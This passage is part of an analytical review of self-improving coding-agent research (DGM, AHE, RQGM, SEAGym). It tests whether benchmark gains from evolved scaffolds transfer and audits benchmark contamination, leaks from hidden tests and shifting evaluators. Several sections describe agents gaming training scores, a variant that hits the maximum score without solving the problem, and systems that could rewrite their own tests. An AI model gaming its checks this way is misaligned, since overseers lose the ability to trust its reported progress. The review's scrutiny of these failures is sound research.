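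Several other papers report similar results. Fu and colleagues evolved Polyglot scaffolds with o3-mini and a Qwen model, and these beat the seed when run with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), whose agents share experience across branches of the search, found the same with a range of GPT and Claude models. Most of its successful changes were to workflow and tools, which may be why they were not tied to one model. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* swapped scaffolds from DGM, HGM and its own system, ELITE, between two models. The scaffolds had evolved only on SWE-bench Pro but were also tested on Verified and Polyglot. In one direction of the swap, ELITE's scaffold came first or second on all three benchmarks. This ranking compares ELITE with DGM and HGM but doesn't measure its gain over the seed.

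### Agentic Harness Engineering: a gain that stayed behind

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a system in which one agent reads reports on another agent's failures and edits the other agent's scaffold, or "harness". Each edit comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix, and the system undoes edits that do not work. After ten rounds with GPT-5.4, AHE had raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%.

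On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved scaffold scored 75.6% and the seed 75.2%, a difference of two tasks. The evolved scaffold did better on Django and Sphinx, and worse on three smaller projects. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a gain as large as the original 7.3 points would probably have shown up. This result gives almost no support to the abstract's claim that the evolved components encode "general engineering experience rather than benchmark-specific tuning".

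The scaffold did use 12% less text per task than the seed, so it may have become more efficient without becoming more capable. Two rival methods that change only what the agent reads used more text than the seed and scored slightly lower, at 74.6% and 74.2%, though these differences are also within the noise.

AHE's results with other models look better. On Terminal-Bench 2, the evolved scaffold gained 10.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 with Qwen-3.6-Plus and 5.1 with a small Gemini model. It also gained 2.3 points with GPT-5.4 at each of two other reasoning settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on the scaffold for methods that a stronger model can work out without it.

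However, these were the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits. The evolved scaffold includes a memory file with 12 lessons from earlier attempts at these tasks, and adding only this file to the seed raised the score by 5.6 points. The lessons could help any model that reads them on these tasks but not on SWE-bench, which would explain both sets of results.

### Same benchmark, different tasks

A less demanding test keeps the benchmark and the model and changes only the tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran AHE with 45 Terminal-Bench tasks for the search, 10 to choose the final scaffold and 34 for the test. The test score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2% both before and after.

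The rerun used a shorter version of AHE, with a budget of five rounds instead of ten, and omitted a component that collects ideas from public sources to ensure that any gain came from the search. With 34 test tasks, a real gain of a few points could go unnoticed. Still, the rerun provides no evidence that AHE's improvements transfer even to other tasks from the same benchmark. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little room to improve a scaffold, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve.

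They also tried another use of the computation, letting the seed attempt each task five times and choose its own best answer without access to the tests. This raised the seed's average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the evolved scaffold scored 67.4%. Transfer tests rarely include this comparison, so a gain that comes only from making several attempts can be mistaken for a more substantial improvement.

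Fu and colleagues describe a failure whose cause is known. SIFT's highest scorer on Terminal-Bench solved 19 of the 50 selection tasks, up from the seed's 14. Over three runs on all 89 tasks, it solved an average of 25 and the seed solved 26. Its main new feature, a program for checking its own work, was switched off by default, so it contributed little or nothing to the higher score. The agent also had a faulty command-line tool that opened a new session for every command but incorrectly reported that it had kept the old one.

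SIFT's judge had spotted both faults by reading the code. The agent it preferred had solved 18 of the selection tasks, one fewer than the highest scorer, but averaged 32.7 on the full set. This shows how easily relying on a small lead on selection tasks can result in choosing the wrong agent, though one search can't establish that judges choose better than scores.

Ding and colleagues looked for such failures across 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark. They split each gain into a part due to shortcuts, a part that the seed could match with the same amount of computation, and a remainder. In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Results were best on SWE-bench, where one small Qwen model gained 33.3 points and 94% of that gain fell in the remainder.

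The remainder is an upper limit on general improvement, and the true amount can be much lower. In two SWE-bench cases, gains of 8.3 and 12.5 points came with no detectable shortcuts or extra computation, yet both scaffolds did worse than the seed on held-out tasks. The gains are consistent with solving four and six more tasks out of 48, which a lucky selection could produce. Inspecting a scaffold for shortcuts cannot reveal this kind of luck, so testing on new tasks is still necessary.

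### The gains measured against noise

The table below collects the transfer results that come with a seed score. Excluding STOP's results, it covers 26 comparisons, only five of which show a gain of at least two standard errors. All five come from scaffolds that evolved on SWE-bench, in tests where the seed solved less than half of the tasks. The seed's weakness with particular models may explain much of this.

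The smaller gains are still some evidence of transfer. Of the 26 differences, 23 are positive, and luck alone would make only about half of them positive. The count overstates the evidence, because many of the differences share a seed score or a set of tasks, and researchers may be more willing to publish transfers that worked. It still seems likely that evolved scaffolds often help a little under new conditions. Most of the tests were too small to confirm a gain of five points, which would take roughly 800 tasks if the seed solved about half of them.

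| Scaffold and source | Target | Gain in points | Tasks | Gain in standard errors | Clear of noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP, noisy parity | Five other tasks | +1.5 to +53.9 | One improver | No margins given | Very likely for 3-SAT |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +40.5 | 200 | 9.1 | Yes |
| DGM, SWE-bench | o3-mini | +10.0 | 200 | 2.2 | Yes, narrowly |
| DGM, Polyglot | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | +1.3 and +1.2 | 225 | 0.3 each | No |
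| DGM, SWE-bench | Polyglot | +14.7 | 225 | 3.9 | Yes |
| DGM, Polyglot | SWE-bench | +4.5 | 200 | 1.1 | No |
| HGM, SWE-bench Verified | Unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks | +5.3 | 207 | 1.1 | No |
| HGM, Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | −3.4 | 60 | −0.5 | No |
| HGM, Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | +1.6 | 60 | 0.2 | No |
| HGM, SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +10.0 | 60 | 1.1 | No |
| HGM, SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +25.0 | 60 | 2.9 | Yes |
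| MGM, Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | +10.0 | 60 | 1.3 | No |
| MGM, Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | +13.3 | 60 | 1.5 | No |
| MGM, SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.7 | 60 | 1.9 | Just short |
| MGM, SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +30.0 | 60 | 3.5 | Yes |
| SelfSearch, GPT search | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +1.7 and +3.3 | 120 | 0.3 and 0.7 | No |
| SelfSearch, DeepSeek search | GPT-5.6 Luna | +4.2 and +1.7 | 120 | 0.8 and 0.3 | No |
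| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | +0.4 | 500 | 0.1 | No |
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2 | DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models | +5.1 to +10.1 | 89 | 0.7 to 1.4 | No |
| AHE rerun, 45 Terminal-Bench tasks | Other Terminal-Bench tasks | 0.0 on average | 34 | 0.0 | No |
| SIFT's top scorer, 50 Terminal-Bench tasks | Full Terminal-Bench | −1.1 | 89 | −0.2 | No |
| SIFT judge's choice, 50 Terminal-Bench tasks | Full Terminal-Bench | +7.5 | 89 | 1.1 | No |

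## Audits of the yardstick: what a fixed set of tasks leaves untested

A transfer test shows whether a gain holds on a second set of tasks, but that set is also finite and chosen by researchers. How informative any of these scores is depends on what the tasks cover, how the researchers picked them, and which models had already seen them.

### How far a score reaches

An agent that solves 30 of 60 tasks has shown that it can solve those 30, but a claim about other tasks needs some link between them and the 60, such as random sampling. If the researchers drew the 60 at random from a larger collection, bounds such as STOP's Lemma 1 limit how far the score is likely to be from the agent's success rate on the whole collection. These bounds don't apply to tasks outside that collection. For example, a random sample of bug reports from Python projects supports a claim about bug reports from those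 projects, but not one about designing new software, and still less one about intelligence.

The score also leaves out whatever the tests don't check. A variant that solves one more task but writes less secure code gets a higher score. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses properties such as safety and robustness, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment with each generation.

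A fixed set of tasks cannot record unlimited improvement, because the score stops at 100%. DGM's rule for choosing parents excludes agents with a perfect score, so the system would never modify one. Even below 100%, a score that rises for 80 iterations could still plateau from the 81st. The abstract of the DGM paper nevertheless refers to "a path that unfolds into endless innovation". The Hyperagents paper is more careful, stating that its results come from finite benchmarks with fixed task distributions and do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

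### Three projects out of twelve

SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 Python projects. Zhang and colleagues list every task that DGM used, and a count by project gives the following:

| Stage | Django | Sphinx | Astropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 tasks | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Next 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Last 140 | 118 | 0 | 22 |
| All 200 | 153 | 25 | 22 |

The full set of 200 tasks covers only three projects: Django, a framework for building websites; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and Astropy, a library for astronomers. Over three-quarters of the tasks come from Django. Most variants attempted no more than the first 60 tasks, which cover two of these projects. The search never used a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, for example, or the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

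The 50 tasks in the second stage come from SWE-bench-verified-mini, an existing subset that Zhang and colleagues describe as designed to be representative of the full benchmark. A subset can match the benchmark in difficulty without matching its mix of projects. The last 140 tasks run in alphabetical order from Astropy partway into Django, so they look like the next 140 names on the list rather than a designed sample.

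Tasks from the same project tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information about other projects. A standard correction for grouped samples gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and $m$ is the average group size, weighted so that large groups count for more. The value of $m$ is about 31 for the first 60 tasks and 123 for all 200. The correlation $\rho$ is 1 if results within a project are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than results from different projects. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 60 tasks and the full 200 each count as about 15 independent tasks. The standard error for a 50% score would then be about 13 points in both cases, so the extra 140 tasks would not make the score a more precise estimate for other projects. With $\rho = 0.02$, the two sets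 count as about 38 and 58 independent tasks. Both values of $\rho$ are guesses, but adding more Django tasks is clearly a poor way to measure performance on other projects.

One of the changes behind DGM's best SWE-bench agent shows how a narrow set of tasks can hide a fault. The change makes the agent try again if its patch is empty or alters only test files. The code treats a file as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. Astropy keeps its tests in folders inside the package, so a patch that altered only those files would count as a source code change. The harm is small, and the benchmark may not have caused the mistake, since the agent's own codebase also has a top-level `tests` folder. But none of the first 60 tasks could have exposed it.

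### What researchers call "held-out"

SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are both subsets of the original SWE-bench. When Wang and colleagues tested HGM's agent on Lite, 93 of the 300 tasks were also in Verified, which the search had used. Subtracting their published scores gives the results for those 93:

| Agent, with GPT-5 mini | 93 shared tasks | 207 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60 (64.5%) | 72 (34.8%) |
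| HGM's best | 64 (68.8%) | 83 (40.1%) |

The seed scored 30 points higher on the tasks Lite shares with Verified than on Lite's other 207. The search cannot explain this gap, because the seed existed before the search began. A more likely reason is that people filtered Verified to keep only solvable tasks, so some of the other 207 may be faulty or unclear. This makes Lite's unseen tasks a harder test than Verified, so a low score on them is not in itself a sign of overfitting.

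HGM's agent gained 4.3 points on the shared tasks and 5.3 on the others. An agent that had overfitted to Verified should have gained more on the shared tasks. The standard errors, about 7 and 5 points, are too large to rule out overfitting, but the figures show no sign of it and support the researchers' use of the 207 tasks as held-out. The projects, however, are not held out, because both subsets come from the same dozen projects and HGM's search had used all of Verified. A gain on Lite is therefore evidence about further bug reports from familiar codebases.

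Polyglot has a similar problem. Fu and colleagues call the full 225-task benchmark "held-out", although it includes the 50 tasks that guided their search. The effect on the score is small. Their agent solved 70 of the 225 tasks (31.1%). If it solved the same 19 of those 50 tasks as before, it solved 51 of the other 175 (29.1%).

The exercises also recur in several languages. DGM's 50 selection tasks contain only 38 different exercises, and one of them, "wordy", appears in four languages. Tasks outside the 50 include a Rust version of "bowling" and a Go version of "dominoes", whose Java and Python versions are among the 50. An agent that picked up a hint about one version might do better on the other. Holding out whole exercises, in every language, would be a stricter test.

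### Hidden tests in the diagnosis

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, but DGM shows them to o1 when o1 diagnoses a failure. Information from the tests could therefore enter o1's proposal and then the next agent's code.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score well by storing the answers. They report inspecting the logs and the modified code by hand and finding no sign of memorised solutions or of overfitting to particular tests. They add that the improvements often carry over to other tasks and models.

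The inspection is good evidence against the crudest form of cheating, a table of answers, which would be visible in the code. The changes that led to the best agents are editing tools, retries and similar features. A subtler influence, such as general advice that happens to suit the way these projects write their tests, would be harder to spot.

The argument from transfer is only partly relevant, because switching models while keeping the same tasks leaves any leaked information in place. The SWE-bench agent's clear gain on Polyglot shows that a good part of the improvement, though not necessarily all of it, was general.

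Rong He's analysis of the logs offers better evidence than either reply. A leak of specific answers should have made child agents unusually good at the task that o1 had read about, and the logs contain no sign of that. The comparison could not detect a leak about what hidden tests generally reward, because such a leak would help with every task equally. Rerunning DGM without the tests in the prompt would check for leaks directly.

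### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Zhang and colleagues had already recognized the first fault. They wrote that SWE-bench was probably in the training data of language models, and they chose Polyglot partly because it was less well known. When measuring self-improvement, some of the effect cancels out, since the seed and its descendants use the same frozen model and so have memorized the same solutions. But it may not cancel completely, because a model that has memorized a fix still has to get it into the right file, and a better editing tool makes that easier. An improved scaffold might therefore raise scores more on memorized problems than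 on new ones.

Tests that reject correct solutions lower every agent's score in a single evaluation. In a search, they also reward variants that happen to meet a test's unstated requirements, and DGM makes this easier by showing the tests to o1. DGM used Verified because people had filtered it for solvable tasks, and OpenAI's audit weakens that reason. The audit makes small differences between late variants even harder to interpret, but a gain of 30 points is far too large to attribute to a few bad tests without further evidence.

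A score can also rise without the improvement it is supposed to measure. In a separate DGM case study, Zhang and colleagues found that one variant reached the maximum score even though the underlying problem remained.

### Separate tasks for editing, choosing and reporting

One remedy is to divide the tasks by purpose, as Hyperagents does in its experiments on paper review and mathematics grading. Results on training tasks inform the edits, scores on validation tasks determine each agent's odds of becoming a parent, and test tasks remain unused until the end. Hyperagents added the validation sets in these two domains because agents that imitate human judgements are more likely to overfit to their training examples.

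The robot experiment has no validation set, but its final test is a different problem. During the search, agents write reward functions that teach a four-legged robot to walk forward. In the test, they write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible, which is best done by jumping. A good reward for walking doesn't produce jumps, so an agent cannot reuse its earlier answer. DGM-Hyperagents nearly always produced agents whose rewards led to jumping, while the customised DGM often ended with a robot that only stood tall. The median test score of DGM-Hyperagents was also slightly higher than that of a reward that directly optimised the test measure.

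For coding, however, Zhang and colleagues kept DGM's task split, which has no validation set, so the same Polyglot tasks are used both to inform the edits and to choose which agents become parents.

Picking the best of a hundred agents by validation score also biases the winner's score upward, so only the test score is a fair estimate of the result. Even so, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the test tasks away from the agents prevents direct leaks but doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score.

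### Evaluators that change during the search

Zhang and colleagues suggest in both papers that future systems should let the tasks evolve along with the agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) implements a related idea by letting the evaluator change. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

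Their system, RQGM, builds on HGM. Every agent in its archive is a codebase that contains an agent for the task, an evaluator, and a meta agent that edits both. In the coding experiments, the evaluator is a code reviewer. The search proceeds in stages called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer grades the patches of every coding agent. The benchmark's own tests also count.
2. Meanwhile, new reviewers evolve. RQGM scores them on a fixed collection of patches whose correct verdicts are already known.
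3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on that fixed collection.
4. RQGM then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

To limit the role of luck, RQGM compares candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate, the 5th percentile of a statistical distribution based on their passes and failures. An agent with 8 passes out of 10 gets an estimate of about 53%, and one with 80 out of 100 gets about 73%. A new reviewer can still be worse than the one it replaces, by up to $2\eta$ if each reviewer's measured score is within $\eta$ of its true score. If the scores are off by up to 5 points, for example, the new reviewer can be up to 10 points worse.

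Iacob and colleagues tested RQGM on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They compared it mainly with HGM-H, which combines hyperagents with HGM's search and keeps its evaluator fixed. On held-out tasks, with the model at low reasoning effort, RQGM's best coder scored 82.1%, HGM-H's scored 75.0%, and the same model in a simple standard scaffold scored 68.8%. At high effort, RQGM's coder scored 85.7%, HGM-H's 82.1%, and the standard scaffold 83.0%.

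Every published score for the evolved coders corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 28, which suggests that the held-out set had 28 tasks. If so, RQGM led at low effort by 23 tasks to 21, a difference that chance could easily explain. Its lead on Polyglot, 71.7% to 69.9%, would be weak evidence even on all 225 tasks. The changing reviewer did no visible harm to the search, but these results don't show whether it helped.

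For the robot task, Iacob and colleagues changed the problem instead of the evaluator. They began with an epoch of ordinary walking, then put a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path. Runs with obstacles had a mean score of 0.365 on the jumping test, compared with 0.306 for runs on the unchanged task. All five runs with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, as did three of the five without. If obstacles made no difference, a split at least that favourable to them would occur by chance more than one time in five.

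### Comparing scores when the measure moves

Changing the evaluator can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. In RQGM's experiments on writing research papers, four automatic reviewers judged the papers of one HGM-H writer. One accepted 1% and another accepted 64%. A search that switched from the lenient reviewer to the strict one would have recorded a sharp drop in acceptance, even though the writer had not changed.

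RQGM deletes old scores for this reason. To check this, Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, and the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new evaluator replaced the old one, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. Deleting the scores solves that problem but leaves scores comparable only within an epoch, except for agents with a fixed yardstick of their own, such as coders with executable tests or reviewers with labelled examples. Paper-writing agents have neither, so each epoch has its own winner, and the researchers have to use outside judges to compare the winners afterwards.

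The outcome then depends on the reviewers. On average, the four reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by RQGM's best writer and 21.8% of those by HGM-H's. One of the reviewers came from RQGM itself, but RQGM's writer still leads without it, 43.7% to 25.7%. However, all four reviewers are language-model agents, and no human reviewed the papers.

For mathematical proofs, removing RQGM's own grader from the panel changes which prover scores higher on average. With that grader, RQGM's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a human-designed prover averaged 4.07. Without it, RQGM's prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed prover averaged 4.08. The human-designed prover also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of its proofs, compared with 48.3% for RQGM's.

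The experiments did improve some of the evaluators. The reviewer that HGM-H evolved accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. RQGM collected AI-written papers that its earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with both kinds and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions. This is an advantage over a fixed evaluator, but the researchers could show it only because they had a fixed set of decisions to compare with.

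### Test environments for agents that change

Another approach leaves the self-improving system unchanged and tests it more often, on more kinds of task. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) turns existing benchmarks into a test environment of this sort. The agent updates its scaffold after each batch of training tasks. At set points, the environment saves a copy of the scaffold and tests it on other tasks without letting the agent learn from them. It also retests the agent on the training tasks to check whether it can still do what it could before.

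The main experiment used 80 training tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and the mathematics and physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Each method went through the tasks five times with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AHE edits the whole scaffold, ACE accumulates written strategies, and TF-GRPO draws lessons from groups of attempts at the same task. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the version with the best validation score.

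| Method | 35 validation tasks | 55 new tasks from the same sources | 80 questions from other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +17.1 | +9.1 | +6.3 |
| ACE | +2.9 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| TF-GRPO | +17.1 | +3.6 | −2.5 |

AHE and TF-GRPO look equally good on the validation tasks but perform quite differently on other tasks. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a validation gain is not enough to establish transfer, which is sensible but only weakly supported by these results. On the other tasks, AHE's 9.1-point gain amounts to five tasks, or about one standard error, and TF-GRPO's loss amounts to two. The validation gains are also too high on average, because the researchers used those tasks to choose the version.

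Repeated tests on AHE's 80 training tasks revealed a breakdown that a comparison of the first and last versions would have missed. The agent solved 34 tasks at the start and 43 at the end, gaining 13 and losing 4 that it could originally solve. After the fourth pass, however, it solved only 6, because an edit had broken the way the scaffold put messages together. The next round of edits repaired the fault.

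A run that used only Humanity's Last Exam did not recover. It reached 47.3% on new questions from the same source after the third pass, a gain of 7.3 points, but scored zero on every set at the end. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the mixed run had more varied evidence for repairing its scaffold, since terminal tasks expose faults in tools and execution that exam questions do not. With one run of each kind, this explanation is only plausible. The number of tasks per update also mattered: the agent improved on new tasks from the same sources with batches of 20 and 40 tasks, but lost about 15 points with batches of 10 and 80.

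Testing so broadly takes a lot of compute. AHE's agent averaged 1.46 million tokens per task. At that rate, testing one version once on all 250 tasks in the training, validation and two transfer sets would take about 365 million tokens.

*EvoAgentBench* (2026) tests whether experience with one task helps with another. It uses agents' records to build a graph linking tasks that require the same reusable ability, such as a debugging procedure or a way of checking results. Tasks are not linked merely because they share a project or topic. A self-improving method can learn only from the training tasks. Its score is the average gain on test tasks linked to those, compared with the same agent without learning, with the model, tools and time limit unchanged.

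This design makes a failure easier to interpret. If the agent gains nothing, the reason cannot simply be that there was nothing useful to learn from the training tasks. However, success shows only that the agent can reuse abilities that both sets of tasks require, not how it would do on tasks that require other abilities.

### The case for keeping the tasks fixed

Fixed tasks make it easier to tell two agents apart. When both attempt the same ones, a hard task lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. If each agent solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference is

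$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-r)}{n}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two agents' results. With different random tasks, $r$ is zero, and for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 50$ the standard error is 10 points. With the same tasks and a correlation of 0.6, it falls to 6.3 points, which would otherwise take 125 tasks per agent. This is why Fu and colleagues chose a fixed subset for SIFT.

Changing the yardstick also costs money, because old scores become useless. RQGM limits the expense by spacing changes further and further apart and by re-scoring old agents only when the search returns to them. If the number of evaluations doubles between changes, even re-scoring everything at each change adds at most twice the original number of evaluations, or 2,000 in a search with 1,000. Re-scoring everything after every evaluation would add about 500,000.

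The remaining reason is safety, because a system that can rewrite its own tests can raise its score by making them easier. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed in the main Hyperagents experiments, and they state that this improves stability and safety but prevents full self-modification. RQGM is less strict, but its agents cannot edit the program that runs the scoring, and a new reviewer must do well on labels that the search cannot alter. The DGM paper raises the further possibility of a component that no agent can modify and that can evaluate the rest of the system and shut it down.
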